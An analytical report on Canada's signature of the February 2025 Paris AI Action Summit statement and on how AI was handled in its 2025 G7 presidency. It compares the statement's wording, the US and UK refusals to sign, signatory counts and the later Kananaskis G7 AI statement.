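# Canada's signature of the 2025 Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and AI in its G7 presidency

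## How Canada came to sign in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Canada signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement) at the AI Action Summit, a two-day meeting in Paris that France and India co-chaired. The think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, counted 61 countries and regional blocs among the signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Canada also held the G7 presidency that year and would host a leaders' summit in June, at which both of those governments had a seat and an effective veto.

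The Paris statement is a political text that governments endorse publicly, but it creates no legal duties. Its effect depends on what governments do at home afterwards. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who holds a research chair in technology and society at the University of Ottawa, expected some follow-through. In Global News' *Trudeau says powering AI without compromising climate change is a G7 priority* (2025), he said that countries tend to follow up joint statements at the national level, and that most signatories of the first summit's declaration were by then building their own capacity.

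### The summits and the G7 presidency

That first summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government invited other states to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The resulting Bletchley Declaration focused on dangers such as disinformation, cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, led the session in which government leaders discussed misuse of frontier systems. The governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. The report came out in late January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

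The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept the emphasis on safety. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau attended by video. Leaders agreed to link their publicly funded AI safety institutes in a network, and Canada launched its own institute that November. AI companies promised to publish, before the Paris meeting, frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites a civil society tracker that found six firms fully compliant, four partly compliant and six falling short.

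France broadened the summit's agenda beyond safety. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes for Paris: trust in AI, its global governance, its effect on jobs, its place in culture and innovation, and its use for the public good. Safety became part of the "trust" theme. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on the safety institute contrasts the risks discussed at Bletchley and Seoul with the greater weight that Paris gave to adoption and innovation. A government could therefore sign in Paris without taking a strong position on how dangerous frontier models are.

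The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. According to Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, the group operates by consensus and has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates yearly, and the country holding it sets the priorities, hosts the leaders and organises the ministerial meetings. The host therefore has considerable control over what the group discusses but very little over what it agrees to. France could issue the Paris statement without two objectors, but a G7 president cannot do the same with a joint G7 text. Canada had encountered this limit when it last led the group, in 2018, and Donald Trump rejected the communiqué (Hemmadi, 2025, *U.S. claims AI for its own as Canada makes push*).

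Canada took over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2025, with the leaders' summit set for Kananaskis, Alberta, in mid-June. Global Affairs Canada (2025) announced three priorities for the year, one of which combined energy security with the "digital transition". Trudeau based his message in Paris on that combination.

### Canada's part in the preparations

On 26 September 2024, Trudeau and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, met in Ottawa and issued the Canada–France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2024). They agreed to coordinate more closely because Canada was about to chair the G7 and France was about to host the Paris summit. Their common objectives for Paris included fighting disinformation and reducing the environmental impact of AI, and they also wanted to promote the use of French in AI systems. They planned to continue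 the discussion through Canada's G7 presidency in 2025 and France's in 2026.

Canada and France had already worked together on AI when they held consecutive G7 presidencies, Canada in 2018 and France in 2019. They used those two years to prepare the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a body for joint projects on responsible AI. GPAI started in 2020 and has since merged its work with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies.

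The declaration already contained much of what Canada would endorse in February: AI that benefits people "and the planet", inclusion of under-represented groups, respect for human rights, and environmental sustainability. Signing in Paris was therefore a smaller decision than it looked on the day, because Trudeau had endorsed the same general aims nearly five months earlier, before Trump's election. Refusing them in Paris would have meant abandoning a bilateral commitment to the host.

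Canada also "accepted to co-chair" the summit's working group on global AI governance, but it is unclear what became of this, and the public record names no Canadian who held the post. The French organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* presents India as a co-chair and does not mention Canada in that role. Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, signed the group's closing statement as its co-chairs. Paul Meyer's *The Paris AI Summit* also gives the co-chairs as France and India, and Meyer, a former Canadian ambassador, would have had reason to notice a Canadian one.

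Canada's own later accounts do not settle whether it co-chaired the governance group. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), prepared in June for the AI minister to use in Parliament, covers how Canada was keeping its "global leadership role" in responsible AI. It says that Canada participated actively in the summits but does not mention the governance group, although one would expect such a note to include a co-chairmanship. Australia, by comparison, publicized a smaller role. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* says that the country sat on the steering committee and in the working groups. This does not prove that Canada never took up the post, but it suggests that the role lapsed or stayed nominal.

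The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months. Its output was modest. Singh and Verdier report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that members mapped the issues that AI governance has to cover, looking for gaps and overlaps. From the outset, the group understood "governance" to include voluntary commitments, codes of conduct and open standards as well as regulation. Members then compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, relying on what each organisation declared about itself. The rapporteurs decided against publishing the review because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check the declarations. They left it with the members and with officials working on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

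The hardest question was how to make different countries' standards and policies work together, and Singh and Verdier call the exchanges on it "inconclusive". They concluded that the world needs a designed system of AI governance, but conceded that the group had not properly debated the point. Even a fully active Canadian co-chair would therefore have had little to show beyond a map and an unpublished inventory.

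### Trudeau's three days in Paris

Trudeau's public programme began on Sunday 9 February with a roundtable on the infrastructure and energy that AI requires, held at the residence of the Canadian ambassador, Stéphane Dion. Amazon, Dell and IBM sent representatives. More than 20 people from Canada and France attended, according to *Advancing Global Cooperation for AI* (2025) by TECHNATION, the industry association that moderated the energy discussion. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it, so the public knows mainly what Trudeau said.

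Trudeau argued that AI needs a great deal of electricity, and that G7 countries should make sure innovators get it from clean and reliable sources so that the demand does not undo progress on climate change. He said the infrastructure had to be built as fast as AI develops, and that nuclear technology would be "a crucial part of the solution". He added that governments should put just as much thought into reducing AI's energy use. CFJC Today's *AI shouldn't only benefit ultra-wealthy 'oligarchs,' Trudeau tells global AI summit* (2025) quotes him making the case for nuclear power more bluntly during the visit: "As an environmentalist, for me, the debate is over." He warned that if democracies did not embrace large reactors, AI running on coal power elsewhere would shape the coming decades. However, large reactors take many years to build, and the press reports do not record him explaining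 how they could keep pace with AI.

Later that day he spoke at the close of an informal GPAI ministerial meeting and dined with Macron. Appearing with Macron, he compared AI to electricity, which some parts of the world still lack. He said a similar delay in spreading AI would be worse and would bring divisions and conflicts as well as hardship for those left out.

The trip made headlines for Trudeau's speech on Monday 10 February, in which he said that AI needed guardrails, transparency and accountability, and that it should serve people in rich and poor countries rather than "an increasingly small group of ultrarich oligarchs" preoccupied with their stock portfolios. He spoke about AI-generated disinformation and job losses, but he also wanted governments to "avoid the kind of heavy-handed regulation that stifles innovation". Much of the speech was an investment pitch that promoted Canada's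 researchers, critical minerals, semiconductor expertise and clean electricity grid. The same day he met the heads of Anthropic, Advanced Micro Devices, OVHcloud, Hugging Face and Arm and, according to his office, presented Canada to them as "an ideal partner for AI innovation".

Accounts of Trudeau's speech differed. The Canadian Press led with his call for regulation, while Meyer thought he had avoided the policy problems of governance and concentrated on Canada's appeal to business. These descriptions can both be right, because Trudeau asked for guardrails but, in the passages that reporters quoted, did not propose who should write them or what companies would have to do differently.

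On Tuesday 11 February he attended the plenary session, and Canada signed the Paris statement. Canada also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention that day. Unlike the statement, the convention is a treaty that can legally bind the states that ratify it.

### The stated reasons

The Office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) explained the signature in a single sentence of its trip summary, describing the text as a joint Leaders' Declaration that reinforces Canada's approach to AI and keeps the technology's development in line with human rights, the public interest and environmental protection. According to the accompanying notes, the declaration also calls for inclusive dialogue and for consistency with work already under way at the UN, the OECD and the network of safety institutes, all of which Canada belonged to. By the government's own account, then, signing meant endorsing principles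 it already professed and forums in which it already sat. That was a good reason to sign, but it also suggests that signing demanded little of Canada. The office did not mention the American and British refusals to sign.

It devoted more space to the G7, where Canada would use its presidency to "responsibly power, adopt, and share AI". Powering AI meant helping partners get clean and reliable energy for it, and using AI to build more dependable electricity grids. Adopting it meant helping small and medium-sized businesses use AI to raise their productivity. Sharing it meant spreading the technology internationally so that prosperity "remains inclusive".

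The only reference to safety in this list is the word "responsibly", although fifteen months earlier the Canadian government had led the ministers' discussion of frontier AI misuse at Bletchley. One plausible reason is that any G7 member could block an agreement. Hemmadi pointed out that the agenda would require Canada to get the United States, France and others with differing interests to agree. Energy and small-business productivity were easier subjects to raise with the Trump administration than guardrails. No official gave this as the reason, and the aims also fit priorities that Canada had set for the whole presidency.

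### Was Canada siding with Europe?

Two things that week encouraged people to read more into the signature. Trudeau had announced that he would resign once the Liberal Party chose a new leader, so someone else would host the G7 leaders in Kananaskis. Relations with Washington were also quickly getting worse. On the Sunday of the roundtable, as Karadeglija (2025) reported for The Canadian Press, Trump said he would put 25 per cent tariffs on all steel and aluminum imports, including Canada's, and repeated that he wanted Canada to become the 51st state. Trudeau went straight from Paris to Brussels to meet the leaders of the European Union.

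*Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*, an article on the technology news site BetaKit, inferred that the statement, the treaty and Trudeau's remarks together indicated that Canada was aligning with the EU's pro-regulatory approach rather than with the American administration, which denounced "excessive" regulation. Some Canadian business leaders preferred the American position. Harley Finkelstein, the president of the e-commerce company Shopify, shared the Paris speech of the US vice-president, JD Vance, with the comment "Optimism over fear."

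Officials never said that Canada was choosing Europe's rules over America's. The prime minister's office cited the proposed tariffs as a reason to speed up work with transatlantic partners on trade, defence and security as well as AI. In the same release, it described the meetings with AI executives as a way to deepen commercial ties in both the United States and the EU. Trudeau's warning about heavy-handed rules is also hard to reconcile with a move towards European regulation, as is the fact that the government's own AI bill, part of a larger package known as Bill C-27, had stalled and looked unlikely to return.

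The best evidence against the strong version of BetaKit's reading is probably that China, Japan and the United Arab Emirates also signed, and none of them was adopting the EU's approach. Hemmadi's description seems more accurate. He describes Vance and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, as offering opposing visions, while Trudeau argued for cooperation among "like-minded partners" and for considering both competition and safety. The tariffs may well have made siding with Europe more attractive that week, but Canada had agreed to most of the statement's substance with France the previous September.

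## What the Paris statement says, and why Washington and London refused it

Canada signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has six numbered paragraphs and fewer than a thousand words. A footnote limits it to civil uses of AI, the same scope as the earlier summits.

### The six paragraphs

The statement's first two paragraphs describe the summit and its aims, including helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. They also leave room for each country to make its own decisions. Countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", and the statement supports open AI models only as far as each country's own rules allow.

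In the third paragraph, signatories acknowledge existing work on AI by bodies such as the UN, the OECD, the African Union and the G7. The G7 entry includes the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the group began in 2023. Signatories then affirm six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- keeping AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
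- helping innovation thrive while avoiding market concentration
- deploying AI in ways that benefit labour markets and sustainable growth
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The most tangible of the statement's three measures is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support shared data, computing power, auditing and open tools. It became a foundation with $400 million in starting funds from the French government, other governments, philanthropies and companies including Google, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported a target of $2.5 billion over five years. The Élysée's press copy names nine founding members of the platform (France, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, India, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria), and another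 official copy names ten. Canada is on neither list and does not appear to have joined since.

The signatories note that they discussed energy, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcome an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency. Trudeau had made energy his theme that week, yet the passage sets no target for clean power and does not require companies to disclose what their data centres consume. France put more of its environmental effort into a separate Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. It started with 91 partners, of which only ten were countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The signatories also recognise that they need to know more about how AI affects jobs, and they propose a network of observatories to study this.

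The fourth paragraph covers governance. It lists many subjects for "global reflection", from safety and human rights to linguistic diversity and intellectual property, and reaffirms two UN projects from the Global Digital Compact: a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel on AI. One sentence changed late. In the copy that the Council of the European Union (2025) circulated on 7 February, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which the summit's working group had done. In the final text they only "take notes" of discussions in other forums. A draft of 30 January already had that weaker wording, so the drafters seem to have tried both versions.

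The fifth paragraph covers trust and safety in three sentences. Signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety, commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and promise to keep working on transparency and on the risks to "information integrity", mostly disinformation. The sixth paragraph lists upcoming events.

### What a signatory could break

No court could enforce a political statement like this one, but critics could still accuse a government of ignoring it, depending on how firmly its verbs commit signatories to act.

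| Wording | What it covers | How a government could break it |
|---|---|---|
| "have affirmed" | The six priorities | Only by openly rejecting one of them |
| "have launched" | The public-interest platform | It could not, unless it was a founding member |
| "have discussed" | AI and energy | It could not, since the discussion is over |
| "recognize" or "underline the need" | Research on jobs, dialogue, "global reflection" | By denying the need |
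| "acknowledging", "commend", "note" | Earlier initiatives and summits | It could not |
| "reaffirmed their commitment" | The UN dialogue and scientific panel | By obstructing either one at the UN |
| "will keep addressing", "continue" | Information integrity, transparency, "concrete actions" | By abandoning that work altogether |

Only the last two rows contain anything like a commitment. Canada had already accepted the UN projects in September 2024, when the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact. The promise to "continue" doesn't specify how much anyone must do, and the statement has no deadlines, sums of money or reporting duties. It attributes even the reaffirmed UN commitment to "participants" in the summit, who came from over 100 countries and included the American delegation.

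Governments had been more specific in Seoul nine months earlier. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, an article on the 30 January draft, they agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready to consider before Paris. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, and it contains no comparable goal that critics could fault a government for missing.

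Canada's official summary made the statement sound somewhat firmer than it is. The Prime Minister of Canada used the word "ensures" to describe its effect on AI development, but the statement imposes no obligations and so cannot ensure how AI is developed. The summary also names the OECD, which appears in the statement only in the list of existing initiatives, and the network of safety institutes, which does not appear at all. The network held its second meeting during the summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, so a Canadian official may have confused the two events. The mistake matters a little because it wrongly links the signed statement to safety testing.

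### How many signed

Press counts of the signatories varied because the official lists did. The Élysée's press copy numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia, so it names only 57. The Canadian version, which CNW (2025) distributed on 12 February, corrects both errors and lists 58 countries, including the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

Most of the published figures reflect different ways of counting those names. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* gave 58 countries. Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* gave 57 and counted the Vatican and the two regional bodies separately. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gave 60 "countries", presumably by including those bodies. CSIS gave 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than the Canadian list supports, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for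 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64.

The best count is 58 countries on 12 February and 61 on the fullest official list, the copy on the Icelandic government's website. The EU and the African Union Commission also signed and are not included in either figure. Iceland is not on the Canadian list, and the lists probably differ because a few governments joined after the summit. A footnote in the Icelandic copy names the United Kingdom as a member of the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, a separate initiative cited in the statement's opening paragraph, rather than as a signatory.

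The Élysée's press copy lists another 13 organisations as signatories, including the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. Canada omits them from its version, which fits its description of the text as a Leaders' Declaration.

### London's reasons

A British government spokesperson told the BBC the same day that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed because it thought the text offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security".

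Members of the House of Lords asked ministers for a fuller explanation. Lord Vallance repeated both points in a written answer of 26 February (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April, Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). The Earl of Effingham raised the refusal again on 7 July, in a debate on AI and the news media that Parallel Parliament also records. Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, replied by letter on 24 July in almost the same words the spokesperson had used in February. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

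Both complaints are accurate. The statement does not contain the words "national security", and its governance paragraph leaves open who should do what. Meyer, who found the British refusal hard to explain, made much the same criticism, that the text gave little guidance on how or where the dialogue it called for would take place. Twycross's point about sustainability also makes it unlikely that the environmental language put Britain off. Britain's later support for the Paris Call, a 2026 text on AI safety and security, is consistent with the government having wanted more about security.

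Britain's stated reasons don't explain why it refused a weak text instead of signing it and complaining. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. MLex quotes the AI minister, Feryal Clark, saying only that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with". In PYMNTS, an unnamed British source mentioned specific language that Britain could not get amended, but did not identify it.

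Meyer wondered whether Britain had followed Washington because of the "special relationship" more than because of the text's deficiencies. Downing Street denied it. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*. Both motives could have played a part. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer before the summit that the draft contained little except platitudes, and that Britain should "strongly consider" staying out if the Americans did. The British government probably saw the decision in much the same way. If it saw little value in the text, it had little reason to annoy the Trump administration by signing it, but no document shows that officials reasoned this way.

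### Washington's reasons

The United States gave no formal reason for refusing, Law Gazette reported, so the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from Vance's speech to the summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He argued that American AI should remain the world's standard, that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs. He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also warned against depending on cheap technology from authoritarian states. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, took this as a reference to China, which signed the statement.

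Vance's speech reflects the administration's mood well but is a poor guide to its objections to the statement. The European laws he criticised already existed, and the statement, which does not contain the word "regulation", added nothing to them. Some coverage obscured this; Law Gazette, for example, called the text a statement in support of AI regulation and quoted a demand for "a strong, inclusive global governance framework", a phrase that is not in the signed version.

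Second-hand reports are more specific about what American officials disliked. CSIS wrote that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentioned reported American concerns about wording such as "sustainable and inclusive AI". These reports are plausible, because those words are in the statement's title and the Trump administration was opposing diversity and climate policies at home.

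The French organisers could have foreseen the refusal. Transformer predicted it the week before the summit because of these words, and the draft it published is almost identical to the final text. A source close to the organisers told PYMNTS that they had expected the Americans to abstain. France and India apparently preferred to keep the language even if it meant losing the signature. Both Washington and London accepted the G7 text that Canada steered through in June.

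### Too little about danger?

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who wanted governments to do more about AI. Bengio wrote on X that, given the science, leaders should take major risks much more seriously. "The summit missed this opportunity," he added. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) quotes the post. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement published by the company, he said international talks should deal more fully with the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and with the dangers of powerful systems acting autonomously. He also said governments should enforce the transparency of companies' safety plans.

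Bengio and Amodei were judging the summit as a whole, but others criticised the statement itself. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, another campaign group, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the statement had no tools to hold companies accountable for harm. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, noted that it does not even mention Bengio's International AI Safety Report.

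The statement's wording supports them. At Bletchley, governments had written of "significant risks" and of problems controlling AI systems. In the Paris statement, the word "risks" occurs once, in the phrase about information integrity. This was probably deliberate. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Some observers welcomed the change. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, thought the summit's lasting result was a chance to marginalise existential risk permanently.

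Defenders more commonly argued that a broader agenda had attracted a broader group of signatories. CSIS counted 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 in Seoul, and considered the Paris declaration the most inclusive of the three. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* noted that "Global Majority" countries, meaning those outside the rich West, had endorsed it. This is a merit in a text about digital divides, because the countries those divides disadvantage had a say in it.

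But the argument is weaker than it looks for China and India, because both had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, which covered severe risks. So had Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The African newcomers on Canada's list were Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and the African Union Commission. Six Bletchley signatories were missing: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines. Wildeford, who pointed out the last four in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, blamed the "ill-advised statement" for fracturing the international community. That is too strong for those four, whose reasons nobody seems to have reported. Still, a broad list of signatories did not make up for losing the United States, which has the leading AI companies.

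Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, thought both sides were paying too much attention to the communiqué. He told Computer Weekly that what matters is "institutions, money, change and delivery", and gave Current AI and the sustainability coalition as examples. By that standard, Canada's signature seems even less significant, because Canada did not help found the platform.

### Reactions in Canada

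Canada's signature put it at odds with its largest trading partner, but Canadians reacted mostly to Vance and to the mood of the summit. Finkelstein, at Shopify, had fully sided with Vance. Sara Hooker, then vice-president of research at Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models, was more detached. She wrote that the summit's trend was "one of realism" and that "fault lines fell along national boundaries", even though more countries had attended. According to BetaKit, she saw Vance's speech as part of a wider shift, in which "even the EU" was trying to balance safety with innovation. If she was right, the disagreement over the statement made the governments seem further apart than they were. At the same summit, Macron and von der Leyen both promised to cut red tape.

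Meyer was more worried, calling the American and British absence the "most troubling" feature of the outcome. He thought China had signed in the hope of leading on AI governance later. He said Canada "had no problem in signing on", but he was less sure how much attention it would give to global governance standards during its G7 presidency, and he warned that a change of government that year might interfere.

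## AI in Canada's G7 presidency, from Kananaskis to Montréal

Mark Carney, a former central banker whom the Liberal Party had chosen as its new leader, replaced Trudeau as prime minister on 14 March 2025, Deutsche Welle reported, and hosted the G7 summit in Kananaskis three months later. The Liberals stayed in power and kept most of the plan for AI. *Canada 2025*, a page by the International Energy Agency, lists energy security and the digital transition as a single priority for the presidency, as in January. In May the government of Newfoundland and Labrador hosted a workshop with the OECD on AI and small business. A G7 guide later drew on the workshop's findings.

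When the summit ended, the Prime Minister of Canada listed "Adopting, powering, and sharing artificial intelligence" among its results. This wording put adoption first and omitted "responsibly", unlike Trudeau's version in February, which was to "responsibly power, adopt, and share AI".

The leaders agreed to six statements on narrower subjects, by the count in the G7's (2025) chair's summary, and a short one on Israel and Iran, but issued no overall communiqué. A Canadian official quoted in Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025) said there was no joint statement on Ukraine because the United States had wanted weaker language on Russia than the others. Trump flew home a day early because of the Israel–Iran conflict. The United States still endorsed the AI statement, as did Britain, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Both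 countries had refused to sign the Paris statement four months earlier.

### What the leaders agreed

Like the Paris statement, the G7 Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity (the Kananaskis statement) creates no legal duties. But it is about twice as long, at 1,804 words including its annex (Kirton, 2025, *G7 AI Governance*), and it contains more tasks that could later be checked. The Japanese foreign ministry's copy of the text (G7, 2025) groups these tasks under four commitments.

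The first is to speed up the use of AI in government. Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge" and promised to host "Rapid Solution Labs" to find ways around the obstacles public bodies face in adopting AI. A new G7 AI Network of government experts would support the challenge, write a roadmap for scaling up successful projects and compile a catalogue of open-source tools for members to share. The leaders said that all this should respect human rights and privacy and promote transparency, fairness and accountability. These safeguards, the firmest in the statement, apply only to governments' own use of AI.

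Trudeau's February agenda had not mentioned the public sector. Tech7, which represents the G7 members' technology industries, had asked for more AI in government, and Marconi (2025), in *Taking Stock of Canada's 2025 G7 Presidency in the Digital Domain*, concludes that industry recommendations contributed significantly to the G7's work. That work did overlap with Tech7's request, although governments short of money had their own reasons to want more efficient services.

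The second commitment, set out in an annex called the AI Adoption Roadmap, concerns small and medium-sized firms. Members would keep funding programmes that help these firms adopt AI, publish a "blueprint" of policies and worked examples, expand exchanges of skilled people between countries, and produce tools that increase trust in AI. Canada put its own money mainly into this commitment. Its Prime Minister announced up to $185.6 million for adopting and commercialising AI, including $174 million over three years for a domestic programme, AI for Growth.

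Third, the leaders promised to deal with AI's demand for electricity and to use AI to improve energy systems. They told their ministers to deliver a work plan for this before the end of the year, the only firm deadline in the text. Fourth, they promised to widen access to AI in developing countries, mostly through existing programmes.

### Set against the Paris statement

| | Paris, February 2025 | Kananaskis, June 2025 |
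|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy"; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | AI that is "secure, responsible, and trustworthy"; neither summit mentioned |
| Energy and environment | AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet"; an observatory on energy use | "Secure, resilient, and affordable" energy systems; a work plan by the end of the year |
| Work | A network of observatories to study effects on jobs | A voluntary collection of best practices for preparing workers |
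| Poorer countries | Help with building AI capacity; a UN dialogue on governance | Investment in local projects; sharing with universities "on mutually agreed terms" |

The change from "safe" to "responsible" departed from the G7's own language. The group's leaders had used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in 2024, and the Paris summit used it too. At Kananaskis, "safe" appeared only in the title of the 2024 action plan on AI at work. Kraus (2025) pointed out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that "safety" did not appear at all. G7 digital ministers kept the new wording when they later met in Paris, using "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" in their declaration, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*.

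The Kananaskis text also largely drops two words from the title of the Paris statement that American officials had reportedly disliked. "Inclusive" never appears, and "sustainable" occurs only in the name of an existing development programme. The leaders twice said that AI should promote "our national security", a term missing from the Paris text. This nominally met one of Britain's stated objections, but the leaders did not go into the "harder questions" that Britain had said it wanted addressed.

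On energy, the Kananaskis statement sets weaker aims than the Paris statement but provides for more follow-up. It does not contain the words "clean" or "climate", both of which Trudeau had used in February when he talked about power for AI. The G7 leaders acknowledged that AI puts pressure on grids and has "negative externalities", meaning harms to third parties, but did not specify them. They said they would cooperate in ways that support their "respective national and international commitments", which allowed each government to keep its own climate policy or have none. However, they gave their ministers a task with a deadline, whereas the Paris signatories had mostly recorded a discussion about energy.

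The Paris signatories and the G7 leaders differed little on work. Besides calling for research, the Paris signatories mentioned working conditions and "social dialogue", which usually means talks with unions. The G7 leaders recalled an earlier promise on "decent work", noted that people in cultural industries worry about job security, and encouraged girls and "communities left behind by globalization" to study science and technology. Neither group said how it would prevent large-scale job losses, an omission that Global News noted in the G7's case.

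For poorer countries, the most important difference was who took part. Kenya, Nigeria and others had signed the Paris statement, while at Kananaskis seven rich countries and the EU wrote that they "hear the concerns" of developing-country partners. The G7 statement also omits the UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI governance, which were the closest thing to a commitment in the Paris statement. But the G7 leaders cited the UN's Global Digital Compact on digital divides, and the programmes they promised to work through include Current AI, the foundation that came out of the Paris summit. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris statement, thus accepted a reference to its main practical product.

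Canada's spending on this part was modest, about a tenth of what its own small firms were to get. The IDRC, its government-funded development research agency, put $1.5 million into computing infrastructure for poorer countries, on top of Canada's $16 million commitment to an existing programme, AI for Development.

All three parts of the February agenda therefore remained. "Power" was no longer linked to clean energy, "adopt" now included government, and "share" had the same aim but no longer used the word "inclusive".

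### How many commitments dealt with risk?

Kirton belongs to the G7 Research Group, a network based at the University of Toronto that has tracked the summits since 1987. Its analysts split each summit text into separate commitments, which the group describes as "collective, precise, future-oriented, politically obligatory", and label them by subject. Kirton says 21 of the 24 AI commitments made at Charlevoix in 2018, when Canada previously hosted the leaders, dealt with risks, compared with 8 of the 47 made at Kananaskis.

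These figures depend on how the analysts split sentences into commitments. They counted one Charlevoix pledge, to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals in AI, as three commitments, but counted the three tasks of the new G7 AI Network as one. The published lists actually have 23 entries for Charlevoix and 48 for Kananaskis. Twenty-two of the Kananaskis entries come from the annex on small firms, where one wouldn't expect much about risk. Without the annex, the share of Kananaskis commitments that deal with risk rises from 17 to 23 per cent.

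The definition of "risk" is a bigger problem. Kirton identifies the eight Kananaskis commitments he counts as addressing risk, but gives only a total for Charlevoix. That total excludes only two or three commitments, so it must include several pledges on training workers or involving women in AI, which don't mention any danger. He did not count a similar Kananaskis pledge about girls and women as a risk commitment. The true gap is probably much narrower than 88 against 17 per cent.

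I doubt a stricter count would reverse the result, though. The Kananaskis statement has nothing comparable to the leaders' 2018 promises to promote research on safety, provide guidance on human intervention in AI decisions, and encourage companies to address liability and misuse.

### Common ground, or agreement by omission?

Marconi, a researcher at the Italian institute IAI, considers the presidency a success. She describes a "digital exception" at a summit where leaders disagreed on much else, and credits Canada with turning earlier G7 principles into practical measures. Macron said Carney had "held the group together". Canada could not take American support for a joint AI text for granted after Trump's rejection of the 2018 communiqué and the refusals to sign the Paris statement.

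Kraus reads the same text as part of a retreat from the G7's earlier work on AI's dangers. After ChatGPT's release, the G7 had asked developers, in a code of conduct, to test their models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. In 2025 its leaders did not mention such dangers, or even deepfake fraud. Shamir and Khullar (2025), two analysts at RAND Europe, complained in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the summit mostly left out governance of the leading models. They thought members could have agreed to jointly research what models can do, share intelligence on AI-enabled attacks, and coordinate disclosure by companies, without giving up any competitive advantage.

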